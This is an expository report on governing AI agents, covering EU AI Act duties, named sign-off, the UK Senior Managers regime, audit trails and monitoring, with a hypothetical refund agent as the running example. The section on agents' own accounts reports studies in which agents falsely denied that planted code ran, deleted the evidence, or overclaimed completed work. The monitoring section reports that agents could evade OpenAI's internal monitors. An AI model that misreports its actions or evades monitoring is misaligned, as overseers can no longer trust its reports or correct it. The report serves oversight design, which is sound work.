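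Herbosch, of KU Leuven, defends existing tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, in an article that The Regulatory Review summarises. He opposes "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive, and thinks the law needs specific refinements for agents rather than an overhaul. For example, courts could treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, like a faulty car part. In his view, the distinctive liability problems arise only with complex systems and with systems that benefit third parties. The US Federal Trade Commission has also maintained that the laws it enforces contain no exemption for AI.

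Other scholars in the same survey think existing law fits agents badly. Busch, of the University of Osnabrück, points out that EU consumer law relies on telling buyers about a product before they decide, which does little good when an agent makes the purchase. Lee, of the University of San Diego, is concerned about developers who keep influencing an agent after a user has put it to work. A developer could set up a shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue with the developer, and the user would never see the instruction. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has no clear category for such a developer. These objections concern particular doctrines, and Herbosch could reply that courts and legislators have repaired doctrines before. A harder problem is that enforcement after harm depends on somebody noticing the harm and being able to trace it.

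### Set the duties in advance

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on companies before anyone is hurt. The European Commission justifies the Act by pointing to the risks that some systems pose to safety and fundamental rights, and to the legal uncertainty that would follow if each member state made its own rules. Duties in advance also have a practical justification, because a job applicant whom an agent rejects may never learn that software made the decision, let alone prove that it was unfair.

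The Act has no separate category for agents, but the Commission considers that its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. Most of its demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that must undergo an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use that the Act lists in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An agent that ranks job applicants or judges whether a person can repay a loan would normally be high-risk, but one that handles retail refunds would not.

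Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on a system's purpose, so greater autonomy does not by itself make an agent high-risk. To determine that purpose, the Commission will look at the provider's instructions, contracts and advertising. If a provider markets an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk. A sentence in the terms of service excluding those uses is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

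Adding a person to approve decisions does not change the class either. The European Commission would exempt some narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never a system that profiles people. It would also treat linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a company could not avoid the rules by dividing recruitment among five agents whose separate jobs sound harmless. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

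The Act divides duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties, and the law firm Steptoe lists them in *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024).

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Manages risks and the quality of data | Follows the instructions for use |
| Builds in logging and human oversight | Assigns oversight to competent people with training, authority and support |
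| Supplies instructions for use | Checks that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Registers the system in an EU database | Monitors the system |
| Sets out staff responsibilities in a quality management system | Informs others and suspends use if a risk appears |

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

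A deployer acquires a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer used the general-purpose platform behind its refund agent to shortlist job applicants, it could become responsible for every duty in the left-hand column of the table.

Few of these duties apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products. The main dates are now these:

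| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

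A high-risk agent already in use when the rules for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. Agents change often, so the exemption may be short for many companies. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Only a few of the Act's rules apply to the refund agent. Since August 2026, customers must be told at the start of their first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* notes that the Commission's guidance gives agents as an example of systems covered by this duty. The duty falls on the provider, which the Act defines to include an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. The retailer configured its agent on a rented platform, so it may well count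 as a provider. The retailer must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The Act's high-risk rules do not require it to measure how many valid claims the agent refuses. When the Commission prepared its original proposal, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act suits agents poorly even where it applies. Lawmakers assumed that a company can define a system's limits when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each party has a clear role. All of these assumptions are less reliable for an agent that adapts its actions and uses new tools. As an example, Gardhouse and colleagues describe experiments in 2025 in which Anthropic's model Claude ran office vending machines. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices but lost over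 $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved since then, but a test in one setting can still be a poor guide to how an agent will perform in another.

Detailed rules also depend on standards and institutions that others must set up. The EU delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards that would help providers comply and the national bodies that would assess providers were late. A company could adopt its own access controls in the meantime, but the people the Act is meant to protect have to wait for the duties to take effect.

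### Where the views overlap

These approaches are less separate than their supporters sometimes suggest. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi claim that existing frameworks operate "exclusively at the policy layer", but the EU requires providers of high-risk systems to build in logging, and IMDA prefers limits built into a system's design to limits written in a prompt. IMDA would also tie each agent's permissions to an identity, and tie that identity to an accountable person, which combines named responsibility with software controls. Even the gateway that Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose would refer ambiguous cases to a person.

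The law can also require both. The EU's quality management rules make providers of high-risk systems set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. In the US, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026 would require consumer agents to act only under documented, limited and revocable authorisation from the user, and to keep records of their actions. An organisation that faces only the threat of a lawsuit would probably choose from the same safeguards. Most of the argument is therefore about who should choose them, and whether an organisation that chooses badly faces any consequences.

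### Where they disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about whether people can supervise agents at this speed and volume. At four minutes each, checking all 2,000 of the refund agent's daily decisions would take about 133 hours, or the full working day of 17 people, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. IMDA concedes that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical, and recommends human approval at significant points, supported by automated monitoring. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi think people cannot intervene within seconds. Both can be right, because a person who can't stop a payment in time may still find a pattern of bad refunds by checking a sample. The EU relies heavily on human oversight for high-risk systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider this approach ill-suited to agents designed to run largely without people.

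Supporters of liability need records that prove what caused a harm. Software can record that the payment tool received a request for €180 and allowed it, but it is much harder to establish why the model made the request. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. Herbosch replies that the problem resembles medical malpractice, where courts already have to decide whether a doctor's mistake or the illness harmed the patient. How much proof is needed depends on who is making the claim. A customer may need to show only that the retailer refused a valid claim, but a retailer that wants its money back from the platform company has to show which part failed. Many organisations are not ready to prove either. In a 2026 survey that Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite, half could not produce a complete record of access to their AI systems within one business day.

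The threat of liability also may not change what companies do. In IBM's 2026 survey of data breaches, AI-related breaches cost an average of $5.33 million, yet 68% of the breached organisations had no AI governance policy. Of the six governance controls that IBM measured in both 2025 and 2026, five had become less common. This suggests that large potential losses do not reliably lead organisations to adopt safeguards. However, organisations that suffer breaches may be more careless than most, and much of the cost of a breach is unrelated to lawsuits.

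Small losses are a harder case for liability. The refund agent wrongly refuses about 17 valid requests a day, which saves the retailer around €1,000 at its customers' expense. Hardly anyone will sue to recover €60. Unless a regulator or a group action brings these claims together, the retailer has a financial reason not to fix the errors.

Finally, the views differ in how much they depend on being able to undo an action. Paying compensation later works fairly well for a refused refund, since the retailer can still send the money. It works less well if the agent emails one customer's address to another, or if a recruitment agent rejects somebody for a job that has since gone to someone else. IMDA therefore treats reversibility as a factor in an agent's risk. The EU's high-risk test does not depend on reversibility, so an agent that can permanently delete a retailer's customer records may be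 subject to fewer duties than one that drafts a shortlist of job applicants for a manager to revise.

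## Who signs off before an agent goes live

No regulator has to approve the hypothetical retailer's refund agent, so someone at the retailer has to sign it off as ready. UK financial regulators want a named senior manager to answer for decisions like this, while some companies divide the work among several teams. Sceptics expect that a named signatory will either approve everything or take the blame for other people's mistakes.

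### What a sign-off has to cover

If a manager signs a form that reads "refund agent approved", nobody can tell later which tools, which version of the model or how much risk the manager agreed to. A useful sign-off for the refund agent might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decides refund requests under the returns policy, and handles no other complaints |
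| Action-space | Looks up orders, issues payments and sends emails |
| Permissions | Can't change orders; pays at most €200 per request |
| Test results | 1% of decisions wrong in a trial on 3,000 past requests |
| Residual risk | About 20 wrong decisions a day, plus the largest loss the permissions allow |
| Fallback | Requests join a queue, and staff take the urgent ones |
| Expiry date | Six months after launch |
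| Changes that cancel it | A new model version, tool, data source or returns policy |

Writing down an agent's purpose, even if it seems obvious, gives staff grounds to object when a colleague wants to use the agent for something else, such as handling warranty claims.

An agent's list of permissions should come from the system itself, because the agent's creator may not know everything it can reach. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* reports that agents in large companies usually run with their creators' access rights. One healthcare practitioner pointed out that a colleague with no right to see patient data could see it through an agent whose creator had that right. The paper proposes an "agent card" that names each agent's owner and developer and records its risk assessment, autonomy and connections, with evidence that it has only the access it needs. The card is still a prototype, and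 the company behind the study, Credo AI, sells governance software.

Test results should show what kinds of mistakes the agent makes as well as how many. When Google and Singapore's government tested an agent that fills in applications for social assistance, the agent included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases, according to IMDA. A test that checked only whether the agent completed the form could have missed this. The size of the trial also limits how precisely it can measure the error rate. If an agent gets 1% of 3,000 trial requests wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. At about 2,000 requests a day, that would mean roughly 13 to 27 wrong decisions daily.

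The fallback has to be something the retailer can do. Deciding all 2,000 daily requests by hand would take 17 people, so the retailer could not keep a promise that "staff will take over". It should instead plan to tell customers that they will have to wait, and set a limit on the queue beyond which it will hire temporary staff.

An expiry date on the approval makes somebody review the agent even if nobody has noticed a problem. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that appears in IMDA's framework, renews its approval every month. Before each payroll run, its human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential for that run alone. The credential specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may transfer (the total of base salaries plus a margin). Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Monthly renewal would be a nuisance for an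 agent that works continuously, but renewing every six months or every year is realistic. US brokers' chief executives already have to certify their firms' trading controls every year.

Some changes should end an approval early. IMDA lists technical changes such as a new model or tool, changes in the business, worsening performance and new legal requirements. It suggests a full governance review for a new model or more autonomy, and a lighter one for small edits to the instructions. That is sensible, but a small edit that gets one digit of the returns window wrong would make the refund agent refuse valid claims. The retailer could rerun its standard tests after every edit and call in the signatory only if the results change. It also needs a contract that requires the platform company to announce new model versions, or the approval could lapse without anyone at the retailer knowing.

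### Which loss the signatory accepts

The refund agent makes about 20 wrong decisions a day, which cost about €1,200 at an average of €60 each. If a malfunction caused it to pay the maximum on every request, it would pay out €400,000 in a day.

A head of customer service who signs off on the agent accepts both the €1,200 running cost that the retailer should expect on an ordinary day and the €400,000 cost of the worst day that the permissions make possible. Someone who signs because the trial went well may be thinking only of the €1,200. A better trial result would reduce that figure, but only tighter permissions can reduce the €400,000.

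Rare malfunctions could easily cost more than everyday mistakes. The retailer would have owed customers about €102,000 of the €400,000 anyway, so the worst day would cost it about €298,000. One such day every eight months would cost as much as all the everyday mistakes in that time. A trial of 3,000 requests covers a day and a half of the agent's work, so it can't show that such days happen less often than once every eight months.

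Customers bear about €1,000 of the €1,200 routine loss, because most of the errors are refusals of valid claims. The signatory therefore accepts a loss that falls mostly on people who have no say in the decision.

Before signing, the head of customer service could ask for a daily ceiling like Terminal 3's. The refund agent normally pays out about €101,000 a day. A ceiling of €130,000 in the payment tool would leave room for busy days and reduce the worst possible payout by about two thirds.

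### Errors over several steps

Small error rates add up quickly when a task has many steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A signatory who saw only the 95% figure would be approving an agent that fails about four tasks in ten. To decide 99% of requests correctly over ten steps, the refund agent would need each step to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

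Real errors are rarely independent. As many as 95% of tasks could succeed if the same few confusing requests cause the failures at every step, but only 50% would if every failure falls on a different task. An agent may also correct an earlier mistake or build on it, as in IMDA's example of an agent that invents an inventory figure and then reorders the wrong quantity. The signatory can't tell from single-step figures which of these is happening, and so should ask for the success rate on whole tasks.

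Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that individually authorised steps can together produce an outcome that nobody authorised. The refund agent could pay one customer €190 for each of 30 kettles, a total of €5,700, without exceeding its limit of €200 per request. The sign-off therefore also needs a limit per customer.

### How three companies in Singapore's framework do it

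Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores determined how much the agent may do alone.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
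|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves them with the user; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Security changes, live software releases | Nothing |

This arrangement is efficient because a manager can approve a whole type of request at once and spend more time on the dangerous ones. But it depends on the scoring. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, yet withdrawing access does not undo what somebody has already read. The retailer would have a similar problem with refunds. It can still pay a customer whom the agent wrongly refused, but it will rarely recover money from a fraudster, so it should score payments and refusals separately.

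The Singapore bank OCBC gives its agents less freedom. At its private banking subsidiary, they read a client's tax and property documents and draft a memo on the source of the client's wealth. The agents start only when a fixed workflow triggers them, and each has a narrow task such as extracting or checking information. Human reviewers check the analysis and make every decision. This makes the system easier to approve, because a wrong memo does little harm unless a reviewer accepts it, but the bank relies on reviewers to notice mistakes.

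At PwC Singapore, the use-case owner is accountable for the report-drafting agents but shares the work with a risk team, developers and reviewers, and relies on them for most of the facts behind the launch decision. This division of duties would matter most if the owner rejected the risk team's advice, but PwC's account does not specify whether the team could then block the launch.

These accounts come from the companies themselves, and none of the companies reports how often its agents made mistakes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no count of wrongly handled requests. OCBC does not disclose how often reviewers corrected a memo. The cases give other companies a workable model to copy, but without error rates, or a comparison with agents launched in some other way, they can't prove that any of these arrangements prevents harm.

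### The UK's Senior Managers regime

The strongest precedent for a named signatory comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016 with banks and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes the regime as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability.

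Before a firm appoints someone to a senior management function, such as head of finance, it must judge the person fit for the job and obtain a regulator's approval. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of who is responsible for what. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, including when they delegate. The firm itself certifies every year that less senior staff who could still do significant harm are fit for their roles.

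The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, reviewed the results after four years. In its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms that answered a survey said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA advised caution because it was surveying firms that it regulates. Lindsay Reid points out in *A recent PRA report on SMCR provides feedback on the regime* that the respondents were also less than 10% of the PRA's 1,500 firms.

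A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board asked bank employees whether their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because employees have less reason to please the regulator. However, the survey's coverage widened over those years, and it had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

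Evidence of consequences is weaker. Firms reduced bonuses after nearly 400 risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added anything to earlier rules on pay. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 people since January 2016, and the completed cases mainly concerned older standards. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* relied on interviews with 45 people at 15 banking firms, and with trade associations and regulators. The regime has probably made responsibilities clearer, but none of this evidence measures whether customers suffered less harm.

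### How regulators apply the regime to AI

The regime has no function specifically for AI. Responsibility for an agent would normally lie with the senior manager of the business area that uses it, or with the chief operations function, which covers a firm's technology. According to DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, consider that the regime already provides accountability for AI. Respondents in the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) also thought existing structures were sufficient.

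Parliament's Treasury Committee disagreed in 2026. By then more than three quarters of UK financial firms were using AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*. The UK has no AI-specific regulations, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, so a lot depends on how regulators interpret existing rules. The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

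The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), which the regulator published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. The examples are meant to help firms apply the existing framework, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect enforcement over failings that the FCA detected at more than 200 firms. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what regulators expect.

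The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the regulator reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

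If Rundle is right, a bank's senior manager can know that they are responsible for an agent without knowing how much testing counts as reasonable steps. The regime does not cover the retailer, but the retailer could adopt the same standard and define it more precisely. If the agent failed, the head of customer service would have to show that they had read the trial results, asked about the worst day and checked that the fallback was realistic.

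### Formality or scapegoat

The regime's yearly certificates for less senior staff give the best evidence that a sign-off can become a formality. Several respondents to the consultation behind the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) called them a "formality". Firms with many certified staff described doing thousands of assessments a year with no clear benefit. The government now plans to remove the certificates from legislation and let the regulators write more flexible rules, as part of an effort to halve the regime's burden. Many of the 58 respondents were firms and trade associations with an interest in lighter rules, and a small minority argued that the certificates support accountability below the top level.

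The government is keeping individual accountability for senior managers, so the complaint is mainly about volume and repetition. Companies with thousands of agents will have the same problem if every agent needs the same paperwork. They could follow Dayos and reserve the full procedure for agents that can do serious damage.

Refusals are a poor measure of how carefully a signatory reviews agents. By the time of its evaluation, the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate for a senior role. But in the year to September 2020, firms submitted 1,360 applications and withdrew 98, and some may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal. The retailer should therefore record every launch that a signatory delayed or changed. If there are none after dozens of agents, the sign-off is probably a formality.

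Expiry dates can also fail for social reasons. UK regulators can approve a senior manager for a limited time, but they rarely do, because imposing a limit requires formal notices that can carry a stigma. The government plans to let firms apply for time limits themselves. If a company gives every agent an expiry date, the date does not mark any of them as suspect.

The UK figures give less support to the scapegoat objection. There were about 7,850 senior roles, but in about four and a half years the PRA received only 16 notices that firms had disciplined senior managers for breaking conduct rules, a number it called modest. Named managers seem more likely to escape consequences than to suffer them unfairly, though some may resign before their firm takes formal action.

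The person who signs off on an agent may be more exposed than a bank executive, because they may have less power. In the Schellman survey of AI governance, the person in charge often could not halt a deployment. If the head of customer service can't delay the launch or demand a lower payment limit, signing off only shifts the blame to them. A reasonable-steps test offers some protection because it judges what the signatory did with the authority and information they had, not whether the agent later failed. The record should also name the engineer who set the permissions and the person who ran the trial, so that each answers for their own work.

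### What would show that sign-off changes outcomes

A company with thousands of agents could randomly assign new low-risk agents to either a full sign-off by a named person or a standard checklist, then count how many in each group have an incident within a year. If 10% of the agents with a checklist had an incident, and a full sign-off reduced that to 5%, the company would need about 435 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Somebody who doesn't know which group an agent belongs to should count the incidents, because a named owner may be more careful about reporting them, or more reluctant.

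Random assignment would be harder to defend for agents that move money. A company could instead introduce sign-off in one department at a time and compare the departments that have it with those still waiting.

Even a retailer with one agent can check whether the person who signed off changed anything before launch, by comparing the engineers' proposal with the version that went live. If the largest possible daily payout fell from €400,000 to €130,000, the review reduced the risk.

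## Who monitors the agent and what the records must show

A sign-off sets out what the refund agent may do. After launch, someone at the retailer has to find out what it actually does, and months later an auditor may have to work out why one customer got €45 and another got nothing. Few people dispute that both tasks require records. The disagreements are about how far to trust an agent's written reasoning, how much of the checking humans can do themselves, and whether close monitoring is worth the expense and the loss of privacy.

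### What an audit trail has to record

An audit trail is a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct an agent's actions, permissions and instructions. For one broken kettle, it might look like this:

| Record | Entry for one refund |
|---|---|
| Agent's identity | The refund agent, under its own login, with the model version |
| Whom it acted for | The customer service department, on a request from the customer who placed the order |
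| Instructions | The returns policy in force that day and the customer's message |
| Permissions at the time | Read orders, pay up to €200, send email |
| Tool calls | Looked up the order, requested a €45 refund, sent a confirmation |
| Results | Delivered nine days earlier; payment accepted; email sent |
| Approvals | None required below €200 |

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose a similar minimum for the records and add each time a person overrides or corrects the agent. They illustrate the list with an email agent but have not tested whether it is sufficient.

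The records have to show the permissions and instructions that applied when the agent acted. If engineers cut the payment limit to €100 in March, the settings in April can't show whether a €180 refund in February was within the limit. A practitioner interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* wanted to trace "the context [the agent] was running under when it made that decision".

Organisations should log an agent's refusals with particular care, because the log may be the only evidence of how the agent handled the request. Payments also appear in the bank's records. The log should include failed attempts too. If a payment tool rejects a €900 request, the tool has worked correctly, but somebody should still ask why the agent made the request.

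A log of every tool call can still mislead, because other software may alter a call on its way to the tool. Suppose a retailer's model requests a refund on the right order, but a faulty connection changes the order number and the payment tool returns only "paid". An investigator who later finds the money in the wrong account will probably blame the model. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) describes existing methods that make this mistake, which read the call and its result but not what each piece of software in between received. Language models that diagnosed failures from such logs scored at most 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while the paper's proposed method scored 0.77. The retailer should therefore log the request twice, as the model sent it and as the payment tool received it.

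### Shared credentials and agents that start other agents

If the refund agent logs in with the head of customer service's account, the payment system records 2,000 decisions a day under her name, without distinguishing them from her own. If three agents share one service account, nobody can tell which of them made a payment. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and that the records show in what capacity it acted, for example independently or on behalf of a particular employee. The organisation should issue these identities through a central register and remove those it no longer needs.

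Large organisations have many identities to track. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite estimates that machine identities, which include ordinary automated software as well as agents, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1.

The chain is also easy to lose when one agent starts another. Suppose the refund agent hands a photograph to a second agent for inspection, and the second tells a third to pay. The payment system receives only the third agent's request. Kurtz and Krawiecka call each such hand-over a potential accountability gap, because agents pass on instructions and credentials through chains that organisations rarely verify. Closing the gap would require each agent to pass on the number of the original request, and the log to record who delegated what to whom and with which permissions.

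Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* also wanted dependency graphs, maps of the agents and tools that each agent can reach. One feared that a supplier's agent might connect to a fourth or fifth company without authorisation. Such a map helps to estimate the damage a compromised agent could do, but only the log of a particular case can show which connections the agent used.

### Why an agent's own account is weaker evidence

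Many agents write out their reasoning as they work and a summary when they finish. Neither is a reliable record, though both are far easier to read than a log. The model generates them in the same way as its other text, and nothing ensures that they match what happened.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with logs of their tool calls in 5,851 real sessions with software developers. The reports covered only a small share of the actions. When an agent had followed its plan, its report tracked what it did, but when it had departed from the plan, the report drifted back towards the plan. This makes the reports less reliable in the cases an investigator mostly cares about, where something unplanned happened.

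Some agents' reports on their own work are false. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) examined 62 trials in which agents ran code planted as a security test. Agents expressed awareness of a risk in 46 of the trials, but only 13 final reports mentioned the problem. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded between 2 and 19 runs in each case. Some agents also deleted or overwrote the file that the code left behind, so inspecting the finished work would not have revealed the run either.

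Agents also give inaccurate reports outside staged tests. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions, which found that 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour were inaccurate self-reports. An agent can misreport its work without intending to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026) studies agents that report unfinished tasks as complete, and treats the problem as a mismatch between the report and the recorded steps.

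Written reasoning may also omit the real cause of a decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets conditions for trusting it. The stated steps must affect the conclusion and include every critical cause. Suppose the refund agent writes that it refused a claim because the returns window had closed. The retailer could rerun the case many times with a later purchase date, within the returns window. If the agent still refuses about as often, the date was not the real reason.

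The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* were more enthusiastic. They called decision traces, which combine the written reasoning with the tool calls, a "gold-mine" for finding faults, and often valued them above plain logs. Traces help because a log of actions shows what an agent did but rarely why. In the Google test of benefit applications, the agent's reasoning suggested that it added needless personal details partly because it assumed it had to include everything it had been given. The testers could check this by changing the instructions. The retailer should keep the reasoning as a source of hypotheses and rely on the log to establish what happened.

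For the same reason, the agent must not be able to edit its own log. IMDA recommends logs that nobody can delete. At Dayos, the biweekly audits cover the agent's reasoning chains and confidence scores. A reviewer who reads only those sees the agent's account of its work without checking the work itself.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents for the logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

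Article 19, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26, in the European Commission's text, gives the deployer the same duty and also requires it to monitor the system. Each company has to keep only the logs it controls, so a deployer that rents a platform without access to its logs may have little to keep unless it negotiates access in the contract.

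Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these do not apply yet and will not cover the refund agent. The retailer could still adopt the six-month minimum, but it should keep logs for longer than that because its sign-off expires after six months, and whoever renews it will want to see logs from the whole period.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical system logs are insufficient even for high-risk uses, because they record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or people not exercising the oversight assigned to them. This seems right for an agent that works closely with staff. The refund agent mostly works alone, so its record of human involvement would be short. It should still show when the agent passed a case to a person and whether anyone picked it up.

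### How many companies monitor their agents

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi report that only 38% of organisations monitor AI traffic end to end, and 17% monitor interactions between agents. They attribute both figures to a March 2026 survey by EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, apparently by mistake. The consortium published a briefing on agent security, which cites a separate EY survey about financial losses from AI failures, according to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*.

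The two percentages come from an earlier survey by Akto, a company that sells security software for AI agents. *The State of Agentic AI Security 2025* (Vineet, 2025) defines end-to-end monitoring as covering prompts, tool calls and outputs, and explains that the 17% figure refers to continuous monitoring between agents. Nearly 20% of organisations had no controls. The survey covered "100+" security chiefs, AI security leaders and architects (Akto, *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report*, 2025). Their employers include technology, financial and health care companies (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

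With 100 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the 38% and seven on the 17%. People who answer a security vendor's survey may also be unusually worried about security. Only 69% of the companies were piloting or running agents. If all the companies that monitor their traffic were in that group, the share among companies with agents would be 55% rather than 38%. The 17% has the same problem, because a company with one agent has no traffic between agents to monitor.

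Other surveys give different numbers, and most come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Salt Security's *The Era of Agentic Security Is Here* (2026) found that 48.9% of organisations could not monitor traffic from software acting on its own. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports both that 65% monitor agent activity and that 42% rely on monitoring as a control, so the answer evidently depends on the wording of the question.

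A company needs to know which agents it has before it can deliberately monitor them. The survey results are closer on how many companies have such an inventory. Akto found that 21% of organisations had a complete, current list of their agents and connections. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI security incidents cost large firms millions, study finds*, reports a WitnessAI survey of 300 decision-makers at large companies, 18% of whom said their security team had listed and approved every agent able to act autonomously.

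*Agentic Explainability at Scale* reports ten interviews and a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. In the survey, 76.1% rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% said the same of automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. The executives could give these ratings without committing any money, so the ratings are weak evidence of what their companies would pay for.

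### Watching alerts, reviewing samples and testing the monitoring

IMDA's illustration of roles lists "post-deployment monitoring" as a single task for product teams. In practice it involves several jobs, and people who are good at one may be badly placed to do another.

Someone has to watch live alerts and act on them within minutes. At the retailer, this could be the duty manager in customer service, with an engineer on call at night. Someone else has to review a sample of cases that triggered no alert. That takes patience and knowledge of the returns policy, and the finance reviewer who already checks refusals for fairness could do it.

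The job companies most easily forget is checking that the monitoring works. If an alert never sounds, the agent may be behaving well, or somebody may have disconnected the alert. Even a leading AI company can have gaps in its monitoring. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that agents could avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring in several ways. At the retailer, internal auditors could test the monitoring, since neither the duty manager nor the finance reviewer should check their own work.

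Organisations need to document how oversight works as well as who is responsible for it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

### What a random check can find

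Suppose the finance reviewer checks a random 100 of the refund agent's 2,000 daily decisions, and one decision in 100 is wrong. The sample then contains one wrong decision on average. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the reviewer finds at least one mistake on about 63% of days.

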